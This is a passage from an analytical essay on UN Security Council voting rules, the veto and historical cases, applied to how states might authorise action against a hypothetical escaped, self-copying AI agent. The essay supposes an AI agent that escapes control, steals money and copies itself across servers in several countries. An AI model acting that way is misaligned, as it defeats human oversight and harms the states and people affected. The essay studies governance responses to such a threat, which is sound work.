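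Both also leave out most of what diplomats would call power. They ignore members' opinions, so two close allies count as no more likely to agree than two enemies. Godfrey reviews one attempt to fix this, the Shapley-Owen index, which places voters on a map of policy positions and estimates how likely each is to determine the content of a proposal that passes. He applies it to the Security Council and other bodies.

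The indices also leave out who writes the draft and whether anyone threatens to veto it. A permanent member can often get a text weakened or dropped just by signalling that it would vote no. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto", and Security Council Report notes that it does not appear in the voting statistics. Any seven elected members can also defeat a resolution by withholding their votes, but they have to agree to do so, whereas a permanent member can act alone.

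### Two kinds of error

A small model helps show whether a voting rule leads to good decisions, which voting indices don't measure. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and it covers only five voters, who represent the permanent members.

Suppose each of five voters independently supports a justified action with probability 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability 0.2. Unanimity then passes a justified action with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and an unjustified one with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. The table compares unanimity with two looser rules. The last two columns show how often justified actions pass when one or two voters have an interest of their own that lowers their probability of support to 0.1.

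| Votes required | Unjustified action passes | Justified action passes | Justified, one interested voter | Justified, two interested voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 0.03% | 59% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% | 69% | 14% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99% | 95% | 78% |

Unanimity prevents almost all unjustified action, but it also blocks about two in five justified actions even when every voter acts in good faith. If one voter has an interest to protect, the rule rarely authorizes justified action at all. Requiring only four votes of five fixes most of this problem when one voter has such an interest, but not when two do. In the invented case at least two do, because the developer is based in A and B does not want a foreign service on its servers.

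To choose between the rules, one has to put a price on each error. Let p be the probability that the threat in a given proposal is real and action against it is justified. Let J and U be the probabilities that the rule passes justified and unjustified actions. If wrongful inaction costs I and wrongful action costs W, then:

expected loss = p × (1 − J) × I + (1 − p) × U × W

With a prior of 5%, one proposal in twenty concerns a real threat. If there are no interested voters, moving from unanimity to three of five reduces the expected loss from wrongful inaction by about 0.020 × I and raises the expected loss from wrongful action by about 0.055 × W. Three of five is therefore better when the loss from wrongful inaction (I) is more than about 2.7 times the loss from wrongful action (W).

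That comparison leaves out the four-of-five rule, which does best over a wide range. Four of five beats unanimity once wrongful inaction is more than about 0.37 times as harmful as wrongful action, and three of five beats four of five only once it is about 13 times as harmful. All of these thresholds rise if real threats are rarer. With a prior of 1%, three of five beats unanimity only if wrongful inaction is more than about 14 times as harmful as wrongful action.

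Drexler and Yudkowsky both worry about AI systems that could do irreversible harm. Such harm would make failing to act much worse than wrongful action, which would favour a loose rule for authorizing action. But wrongful action can be catastrophic too. The UN's founders gave the great powers a veto partly to keep the Council from going to war with one of them, and a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start such a war.

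Better evidence reduces both kinds of error at once, which no change to the voting rule can do. If an independent technical body raised each voter's support for justified action to 0.95 and cut support for unjustified action to 0.05, a three-of-five rule would pass 99.9% of justified actions and only 0.1% of unjustified ones. A unanimity rule would still block almost a quarter of justified actions.

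### Voters who are not independent

The assumption that voters decide independently does a lot of work in this model, and it is probably wrong in several ways.

Governments often rely on the same evidence. Suppose that half the time all five follow a single shared report and vote the same way. Each government still supports justified actions with probability 0.9 and unjustified ones with probability 0.2. Unanimity now passes 10% of unjustified actions, about 300 times as many as before. Three of five passes 13%, so requiring unanimity gives very little extra protection against them. The choice of rule matters much less, but the break-even ratio stays at 2.7 because the shared report halves the difference between the rules for both kinds of error.

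When the Council debated Iraq in 2003, it at least had the UN inspectors as a second source. In the hypothetical case, every government would have only the company's list of machines, so having five governments check it instead of one would help little.

Voters also form blocs. According to Security Council Report, Russia joined every one of the 15 vetoes that China cast between 2007 and 2025. If their decisions were independent, China would very likely have vetoed something alone. But China joined only 10 of Russia's 18 vetoes of drafts on Syria from 2011 onwards, and it often abstained when Russia vetoed alone on other subjects.

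Voting blocs matter most under the four-of-five rule. If two of the five voters always vote together, no proposal can get four votes without them, so the pair has a joint veto that neither would have alone. In the model, the rule then passes 87% of justified actions and 2.1% of unjustified ones, both worse than with five independent voters. Anyone replacing the veto with a four-of-five rule would have to ask whether the Council's five voters judge proposals independently.

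Finally, sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official Council document only if they reasonably expect it to pass, so the drafts that reach a vote are an unrepresentative sample. Nobody can read the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 directly from the Council's record. Security Council Report proposes that an impartial think tank or university document veto threats, recording what each draft would have done and how the permanent member conveyed its objection. These records would somewhat improve the estimates, although members would still dispute whether some of the threats were made.

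### The costs of agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing who would win or lose later votes. They distinguished two kinds of cost. External costs fall on people when others make decisions against their wishes. These shrink as a rule requires wider consent, and disappear when everyone must agree. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They grow with the number of people who must consent, and climb steeply near unanimity because each remaining holdout can demand concessions. Buchanan and Tullock argued that the best rule minimizes the sum of the two, and they saw nothing special about a simple majority.

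In the two-error model, wrongful action is an external cost because it harms a state that voted against it. Failure to agree is mainly a cost of deciding. For most laws, slow bargaining does little harm beyond the lost time. But when an AI agent copies itself every few minutes, the harm grows while diplomats talk, so the costs of deciding rise much faster than in the cases Buchanan and Tullock had in mind. State B could also use the delay to trade its consent for the removal of sanctions or access to the AI service itself.

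Their argument for unanimity also assumes that everyone affected has a vote, but the Council's rule gives only five states a veto. If C and D are not members of the Council, they cannot stop a foreign service from entering their servers or prevent A from vetoing an action that would protect them. A's veto spares it an external cost but may impose a much larger one on nearly everyone else.

Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose stricter rules for decisions that could do more harm to those outvoted, and the same reasoning applies to AI-based defensive action. In the model with no interested voters and a 5% prior, unanimity is the best of the three rules only if wrongful inaction does less than about 0.37 times as much harm as wrongful action. A missile strike on another state's data centre could meet that condition, while deleting a program from a few rented servers rarely would. Article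 27(3) applies the same rule to both, but a body designed for AI could require unanimity for a strike and four votes out of five for a deletion.

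## When the Council has acted and when it has not

Governments vote according to who is involved and what they stand to lose, whereas the veto calculations treated each vote as a matter of chance. After eighty years of votes, it is fairly clear which crises the Council acts on.

### Eighty years of votes

By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, not counting two in private meetings, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

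| Permanent member | Before 1990 | Since 1990 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 114 | 42 | 156 |
| United States | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Of Russia's 156 vetoes, 51 blocked applications to join the UN, so the total overstates Russia's effect on war and peace. The United States cast its first veto in March 1970. It has used the veto more than any other member since then, most often to block decisions it considers harmful to Israel, as Security Council Report notes. France and the United Kingdom last cast a veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a condemnation of the US invasion of Panama.

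During the Cold War the Council imposed sanctions on just two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa. It could back a US-led force in Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Council became much busier after the Cold War ended. The Lowy Institute's *Figure 8*, a chart of passed and vetoed resolutions, shows 20 adopted in 1989, 37 in 1990 and 93 in 1993. Chapter VII resolutions increased even faster, from roughly two dozen in the Council's first 44 years to several hundred since. Many of these only renewed existing missions or sanctions, so the number of new coercive measures grew more slowly.

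Permanent members vetoed ten drafts in the 1990s, fewer than in any other decade. They blocked 30 drafts between 1990 and 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 between 2015 and 2024, or 3.7 a year. The next table gives the most recent figures, counting vetoed amendments as well as whole drafts.

| Year | Resolutions adopted | Proposals vetoed | Vetoes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 54 | 4 | Russia 4, China 1 |
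| 2023 | 50 | 6 | Russia 3, United States 3, China 1 |
| 2024 | 46 | 7 | Russia 4, United States 3, China 1 |
| 2025 | 44 | 4 | Russia 2, United States 2 |
| 2026, to June | 14 | 1 | Russia 1, China 1 |

The Security Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The resolutions it adopts are also less often unanimous. All fifteen members voted for 84% of resolutions between 2014 and 2023, but only 61% in 2025 and 57% in the first half of 2026.

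The drop in vetoes after 2024 is probably not encouraging, because governments had mostly stopped trying to pass resolutions on several major conflicts. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that in the first half of the year the Council did not vote on any draft about Ukraine, Sudan, Myanmar or the occupied Palestinian territory.

### Kuwait in 1990

The strongest example of collective security working is the response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on 2 August 1990. That day the Council adopted resolution 660, in which it found a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw. Fourteen members voted for it, and Yemen did not take part. Four days later the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and on 25 August it allowed navies to stop ships to enforce the ban.

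On 29 November, 119 days after the invasion, resolution 678 gave the states helping Kuwait authority to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. A US-led coalition began bombing on 17 January and drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February.

Several things made agreement possible, and they rarely occur together. Iraq had openly occupied Kuwait, another UN member, and announced that it had annexed it, so no inspectors were needed to establish the facts. Iraq had been a Soviet client, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, cared more about good relations with the West than about protecting Iraq, and his foreign minister joined the Americans in calling for an arms embargo the day after the invasion. China was trying to end its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square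 in 1989, and its foreign minister met President George H. W. Bush in Washington the day after abstaining.

The United States was also willing to do most of the fighting, and other governments paid most of the cost. The US government put heavy pressure on reluctant members and cut nearly all its aid to Yemen after the November vote. So even the best case of collective security involved a good deal of ordinary bargaining.

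The 119 days are a poor guide to how long the Council would need for an escaped AI agent. The coalition spent much of that time moving several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf, and it took time to establish that sanctions had failed. An AI service needs no such build-up. Resolution 660 is a better indication of the Council's speed. The Council adopted it in less than a day, but it contained only a finding and a demand, and the Council was not yet asking any member to accept the use of force.

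### Rwanda and Bosnia

In April 1994 the UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in Rwanda when extremists from the Hutu majority began to massacre the Tutsi minority. Early on, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its troops. On 21 April the Council voted unanimously to cut the mission to 270 people. The genocide lasted until July and killed perhaps 800,000.

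Indifference seems to explain the Council's inaction in Rwanda better than the veto does. Security Council Report lists Rwanda among the conflicts where the veto or the threat of it kept the Council from acting, but no permanent member cast a veto, and the vote to shrink the mission was unanimous. The United States had lost eighteen soldiers in one battle in Somalia six months earlier and wanted no new commitments in Africa. Rwanda's government, whose forces were carrying out the killings, held one of the Council's elected seats.

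The Council changed its mind on 17 May and authorized 5,500 troops. By 25 July only about 550 were in the country, because almost no government would send properly equipped soldiers. An independent inquiry that reported to the UN in 1999 blamed a lack of resources and will.

Bosnia is a clearer case of the Council setting a goal without providing the means to achieve it. In 1993 it declared several besieged towns "safe areas". The UN's military planners wanted about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the towns, but the Council approved only 7,600. Bosnian Serb forces overran one of the towns, Srebrenica, in July 1995 and murdered around 8,000 men and boys.

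Money is the more pressing shortage today. In November 2025 the United States owed the UN's peacekeeping budget $2.4 billion and China owed nearly $700 million. By then the Secretary-General had announced a 15% spending cut and plans to send home a quarter of the uniformed peacekeepers.

The Council can fail to act because of a veto, indifference or a lack of means, and each needs a different remedy. Abolishing the veto would not have helped Rwanda in April 1994, since no majority wanted to act. An army under the UN's own command might have saved Srebrenica, but it would not help Ukraine, because Russia could veto sending it.

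### Syria, Ukraine and Gaza

Russia cast 18 vetoes on Syria's civil war, which had killed more than 250,000 people by August 2015, but the Council still acted on chemical weapons. In September 2013, after the United States and Russia reached a deal, it unanimously required Syria to give them up. Two years later it set up a team, the Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was behind further chemical attacks.

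The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, which investigated chemical attacks in Syria, blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the group Islamic State for others. In October and November 2017 Russia vetoed three drafts that would have extended its mandate, and the team closed. In 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If an independent body that investigates AI incidents needs the Council's renewal every year, a permanent member that dislikes its findings can likewise shut it down.

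On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion. In September that year it vetoed another that condemned its annexation of Ukrainian territory. The only resolution the Council adopted on the war in 2025 was a short American text that called for a swift end to the conflict. The five European members proposed adding a commitment to Ukraine's territorial integrity, but Russia vetoed their amendment, and the five abstained on the resolution.

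The United States vetoed six drafts on the Gaza war between October 2023 and September 2025. All ten elected members jointly wrote the last two, which the United States vetoed on 4 June and 18 September 2025, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's Security Council veto list. Every other member voted for both. China and Russia vetoed American drafts on Gaza in October 2023 and March 2024.

The elected members succeeded once, in March 2024, when the United States abstained on their demand for a ceasefire in Gaza during Ramadan. In November 2025 the Council endorsed an American peace plan and authorized a stabilization force, while China and Russia abstained. On both Ukraine and Gaza, a resolution required a change in American policy, which the ten elected members could do little to bring about.

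### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

The Council's resolution 2817, adopted on 11 March, condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and demanded that they stop, but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) records thirteen votes in favour, with China and Russia abstaining, and 136 co-sponsors from the wider UN membership. Russia then proposed a text urging all sides to stop fighting. It received four votes in favour and two against, with nine abstentions, so it failed without a veto. The Council thus enforced selectively within a single war, condemning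 Iran, which had neither a veto nor an ally prepared to use one, while passing over the conduct of the United States, a permanent member.

The next attempt shows how a text changes when members know a veto is likely. On 21 March Bahrain circulated a draft that invoked Chapter VII and authorized states to use "all necessary means" to reopen the strait, with no end date. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes the bargaining that followed. France wanted to authorize only defensive action, and the United Kingdom apparently asked for a time limit. China and Russia objected to authorizing any force while the draft did not address what had started the war.

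Bahrain first removed the reference to Chapter VII. It then narrowed the area covered, set a minimum period of six months, and changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary". Finally it dropped the authorization, and the sixth revision only encouraged states to coordinate escorts for merchant ships. China and Russia vetoed that version as well on 7 April, with eleven members in favour and two abstaining. China's ambassador later told the General Assembly that resolutions must not give a "veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorized military operations, according to a UN summary of the debate.

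UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador complained that the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks, while Bahrain's foreign minister said the Council had failed to act on illegal conduct. That evening President Trump suspended a threatened attack on Iran on condition that it accept a two-week ceasefire and reopen the strait, according to AP's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*. The pause did not result from a Council decision. A later draft on clearing mines from the strait had 138 co-sponsors but never came to a vote, because China and Russia would probably have vetoed it.

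The quarrel also disrupted Council work unrelated to Iran. China and Russia do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran, which the Council had lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal, are back in force, so they don't recognize the committee that oversees them. Because Council members choose the heads of all their committees as a single package, the dispute left every sanctions committee and working group without a regular chair for the entire first half of 2026. Each month's Council president handled only urgent tasks.

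In September Russia and China vetoed an American draft to continue UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). The vote was eleven in favour, two against and two abstentions, the same as on the Hormuz draft (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). China blamed the impasse on the United States, which had left the nuclear deal and then attacked Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). An AI committee set up under the Council could lose its chair or its experts in the same way, over a dispute about another subject.

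### Which crises get a response

Between 1989 and 2006 the world had 44 civil wars, according to figures presented at the International Peace Institute (2010). The Council adopted 617 resolutions dealing with 27 of them and none on the other 17, or nearly two in five. These figures give a broader picture than famous cases, which can mislead because people remember the worst failures.

In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012), Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt tested two explanations for this unevenness. One is that the UN serves its most powerful members and gets involved where their interests are at stake. The other is that it follows its founding purpose and responds to the most dangerous crises. Using data on international crises from 1945 to 2002, they found that a crisis's severity and potential to escalate predicted UN involvement better than the permanent members' interests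 did, although those interests also mattered.

The result may surprise readers who know only about the Council's vetoes. It arises partly because the study counts mild steps, such as mediation and appeals to stop fighting, as involvement. A permanent member can accept an appeal even if it would veto any attempt to enforce it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the UN will pay attention to a serious AI crisis than that it will authorize anyone to end one.

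Martin Binder's *Paths to Intervention* (2015) examines stronger measures by comparing the Council's responses to 31 humanitarian crises after the Cold War. Binder looked for combinations of conditions, assuming that one factor may matter only when another is present. Four conditions largely explained the Council's responses: how much people were suffering, whether the crisis spilled over into neighbouring countries, how able the target state was to resist intervention, and how much effort and reputation outside institutions had already committed. Great suffering alone was not enough to bring about forceful intervention, which was most likely when some of the other conditions were also present.

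Roberts and Zaum are less troubled than most by this pattern. In their history of the Council's selectivity, they accept that double standards damage its reputation, but they think it is prudent to avoid wars that it could not win or that could bring the great powers into conflict. This argument justifies inaction better in Ukraine, where enforcement would mean fighting a nuclear power, than in Rwanda, where a few thousand well-equipped soldiers might have saved a great many people.

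### Why governments still ask

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, conclude roughly that the Council may add nothing of its own because it follows power so closely. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little independent effect on what those states do. On this view, the Council authorized the Gulf War because the United States had decided to fight and no other great power cared enough to object.

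Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that states would hardly put so much effort into institutions that made no difference. They agreed that powerful states create institutions to serve their interests. But institutions also supply information, make promises more believable and give governments a point to coordinate around, so states can reach agreements they would otherwise miss.

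Erik Voeten applied similar reasoning to the Council in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He described its authority as resting on a pact among elites. Other states cannot easily stop a superpower, but they can make its actions harder to carry out if they all object at once, and they use Council votes to judge when to do so. They take approval as a sign that the superpower is staying within limits they can live with, and action without approval as a warning that it may not be. Voeten doubted that governments value the Council's approval out of a belief that its decisions are especially lawful, fair or wise, since it meets none of those standards consistently.

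Public opinion gives leaders another reason to seek the Council's authorization. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (2004), Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter examined how American presidents' approval ratings changed when the country became involved in military disputes between 1945 and 2001. Council support was associated with an increase in approval of up to nine percentage points, while support from regional organizations had no comparable effect. However, the Council has backed few American operations, and it may back mainly those that Americans would have supported anyway, so the nine-point figure could overstate its influence.

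The Gulf War offers evidence for both sides. The American and British governments maintained that Kuwait's right of self-defence already entitled them to fight, and they would quite possibly have fought without resolution 678. But the resolution helped bring dozens of countries into the coalition. It also helped Bush with a doubtful Congress, where the Senate authorized the war by only 52 votes to 47.

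Realists seem to better explain which crises the Council acts on, but they cannot easily explain why Bahrain spent seventeen days revising a text that China and Russia had threatened from the start to veto.

Voeten's argument fits AI-based defensive action unusually well. In the invented case, a Council decision supported by both B's friends and its rivals would record the limits on the operator of the foreign AI service, and B would know that other governments were ready to object if the operator exceeded them. The decision would not make the service technically safer.

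### Where an escaped AI agent would stand

The cases and studies largely agree on what predicts forceful action. The table sets Kuwait and Rwanda beside the invented case.

| Condition | Kuwait, 1990 | Rwanda, 1994 | Escaped AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is already severe | Yes | Yes | No, nobody has died |
| The harm crosses borders | Yes | Mainly through refugees | Yes, four states |
| The facts are plain | Yes | Disputed at first | No |
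| No permanent member has a reason to obstruct | Yes | Partly, as France had backed the government | No, A and B both have reasons |
| Somebody is ready to act | Yes, the United States | No | Yes, a company with an AI service |

The last condition, which was not met in Rwanda, is the one most likely to be met in the agent's case. Governments refused to send soldiers to Rwanda because of the expense and the risk of deaths. Disabling a program on rented servers requires no soldiers, so a lack of means is much less likely to stop the Council. Governments are also less likely to be indifferent once copies of the agent reach the networks of rich countries, although the Council has so far taken only an irregular interest in AI.

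In 2026, Iran could count on Russia and China, and Israel on the United States. An AI agent that nobody controls would have no such allies, because no government gains from keeping a program running if it ignores everyone's instructions. If governments widely believed this, they might find it easier to agree on an AI crisis than on most wars.

The Council responds to visible harm, but the best time to disable a self-copying program is before it has done any. In January 1994 the UN's commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, cabled headquarters that an informant had described plans to exterminate Tutsi. Officials in New York told him not to raid the weapons caches the informant had offered to reveal, and the Council took no action. An early report of an escaped agent would probably look much weaker than Dallaire's cable, since it would describe only some stolen money and a list of servers.

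The developer and the data centres also have governments behind them, even if the agent does not. If all the copies were in small states without powerful allies, the Council could plausibly authorize their removal within days. The same program running in A and B could lead to the kind of negotiation that stripped the Hormuz draft of its substance.

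## When the dangerous AI comes from a permanent member

A permanent member can veto any coercive action the Security Council proposes to take against it. The governments that founded the UN intended this, but they were thinking of armies. The veto now protects the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work.

### The bargain of 1945

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted most of the Charter's security provisions in 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington. They couldn't agree on how the Council should vote, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the question at Yalta the following February. By the time delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco to finish the Charter, the great powers treated the veto as a condition of having an organization at all.

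Their reasoning was mostly military. Only other great powers could supply enough force to coerce a great power, so any attempt would be a world war. The British government acknowledged this in its official commentary on the Charter, writing that if enforcement against a great power ever became necessary, the UN would already have failed and every member would have to act as it thought best.

The smaller states therefore agreed to obey a body they could not control. In return they got an organization that the strongest military powers would join and might stay in. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and Germany, Japan and Italy had all left it.

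The political scientist Inis Claude, whose *Swords into Plowshares* (1956) was for decades a standard work on international organizations, compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. A fuse is designed to fail when the current gets dangerously high, cutting the power to prevent a fire. Similarly, the veto stops the Council from acting when a great power opposes an action so strongly that it might fight. Claude thought a deadlocked Council was much better than one that a majority could lead into a world war.

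At San Francisco the smaller states mostly accepted this argument about force, but objected that the veto covered much more than that. A Mexican delegate complained that the new order would stamp out the mice and leave the lions unrestrained. Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led an attempt to exempt the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. It failed by twenty votes to ten, with fifteen abstentions.

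The great powers defended the wider veto in a joint statement on 7 June 1945. They argued that even an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so a permanent member had to be able to veto the investigation itself. They exempted only discussion. The Soviet Union had wanted the veto to cover that too, but gave way after an American envoy appealed to Stalin in person.

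Tom Connally, a senator in the US delegation, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would also have torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy to make the point. The committee then approved the voting rule by thirty votes to two, with fifteen abstentions. The objectors won a promise that the General Assembly would consider a conference to review the Charter after ten years. No such conference has met, and all five permanent members must still ratify any amendment.

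### Who the veto protects now

Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as the two leading powers in AI development. If a dangerous system appears, its developer will probably be in one of these two countries, and that country's government could veto a resolution about it.

An exception can arise when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. A copy could then go wrong in any country, and the developer's government might feel little need to protect that copy. But developers usually keep the weights of the most capable systems private.

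Claude's argument for the veto works as long as deadlock is the lesser harm, which is less certain when nobody can stop the AI system. The veto still makes sense for a missile strike on a permanent member's data centre. But an inquiry into a company's records is very unlikely to start a war by itself, despite the June 1945 statement's warning about chains of events. The Charter allows a veto in both cases, so a permanent member can use it simply to avoid questions.

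### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to remove the veto for one dangerous technology, atomic energy. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January, had set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Council's members and Canada. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and it had fewer than a dozen.

The American proposal began with a March report by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The report argued that inspection alone would not work. Making reactor fuel and making a bomb involve the same steps for much of the process, so inspectors in national plants would have to guess at a country's intentions.

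An international authority would instead own or run the dangerous stages, from uranium mines to the plants that made material for bombs. National governments could carry out the safer activities under licence. Any country running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for. If a government seized the authority's plants on its territory, other countries would know and would have a year or so to respond before it had a usable arsenal. The report contained little about punishment.

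President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but insisted on penalties. When he addressed the Commission on 14 June 1946, he listed the offences, which included possessing a bomb, holding material for one, seizing the authority's plants and running dangerous projects without a licence. He wanted punishment to be swift and certain, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", but he did not propose changing the veto in any other field. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

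Acheson thought the veto clause was a mistake. He argued that punishing the Soviet Union would mean war whether or not it had a veto, so the clause only gave Moscow a reason to refuse.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish its own offenders, and the Security Council would deal with violations by states, with the veto intact.

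The Soviet objections to Baruch's version were not all pretexts:

- An authority that owned mines and factories would reach deep into a country's economy, and states friendly to the United States would have a majority on it.
- The Soviet Union would have to open itself to outsiders while the Americans still held their bombs. The United States tested two of them in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the talks.
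- Great-power unanimity was the basis on which the Soviet Union had joined the UN. An exception for atomic energy might not be the last.

Late in the year the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the everyday work of inspectors, though it would still apply to punishment.

On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Commission could only make recommendations. When the Security Council voted in June 1948 on a resolution approving the Commission's work, the Soviet Union vetoed it. The plan would have limited the veto, but it needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which held one. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

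The plan would probably have failed even without the clause on punishment. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. His spies had obtained much of the American design, and he was very unlikely to let foreigners run Soviet uranium mines. Truman had told Baruch not to give up the American bombs until the United States was sure nobody else could build any. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The argument over the veto let both sides quarrel about procedure and gave Baruch a clear principle to defend, whether he won the vote or lost it, but it was not the main obstacle.

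The most relevant objection for AI is Acheson's, that even if a treaty removed a permanent member's legal power to block its own punishment, the member's army would still make punishing it dangerous. His objection is much weaker where the action is itself fairly safe, as when an AI service deletes a program, so a veto-free rule might be more useful there than it was in 1946.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) examined the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They found that radical plans for international control can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's existence, but that this support may be weak and partly cynical. Secrecy played an important and perhaps harmful part. Public opinion could push governments towards cooperation, though it was badly informed and easy to manipulate. Technical experts mattered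 a great deal and needed to be good at politics. Overall, policy looked more like muddling through than grand strategy.

The point about experts fits the plan's own history, since the scientists' draft passed to a financier who added what they had deliberately left out. Secrecy is, if anything, a harder problem for AI. Governments held the atomic secrets in 1946, whereas private companies now hold much of the evidence about what their AI systems have done, and their own governments may not have seen it.

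AI is much harder to control than atomic weapons because it may leave far less time to respond. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report relied on about a year's warning, since a country that seized a nuclear plant would still need time to make bombs. If an AI program escaped, neighbouring countries might have only a few hours.

### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain chaired the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), and South Korea organized another in September 2025.

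The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France called it after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents that summer. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote afterwards in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every such incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France justified bringing AI to the Council by arguing that it gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to do harm. This argument is legally safer than one based on loss of control, because the Council has dealt with weapons of mass destruction many times.

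Yoshua Bengio made the most far-reaching demands in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, where he called for a collective agreement that no company or country should develop AI capable of large-scale harm. He said governments should license the most advanced systems as they license aircraft and nuclear plants. He also said developers should carry liability insurance and prove to independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it.

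Xinhua reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and experts to share warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments, shared tests for loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

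These measures would help prevent or reveal a crisis, but they would not give anyone authority to enter a permanent member's data centres.

The main sources for the permanent members' answers are *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a Chinese-language report that covers all five.

| Permanent member | Its answer on 23 September 2026 |
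|---|---|
| France | States should write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism to govern AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments cannot leave it to companies to prevent a disaster; Britain will seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027 |
| United States | Worries about control justify neither a pause nor new global bodies |
| China | States should cooperate more closely and give development and safety equal weight |
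| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls; international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus |

Barrot compared AI with the atom, which he said the world had managed to regulate. The rules the world eventually agreed on suit the permanent members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows nuclear weapons only to countries that had tested one before 1967: China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other country that joins has to accept inspections designed to stop it building a bomb. A similar AI treaty would regulate most of the world but leave out the countries with the leading developers.

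China's position is the hardest to assess. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the 2025 debate, argues that China sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership in AI and gain influence, especially among developing countries. China also wants decisions made by consensus, so it could still block anything it disliked. As long as the United States rejects international oversight, China risks little by supporting it, and nobody can tell how much intrusion China would accept.

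### The American position

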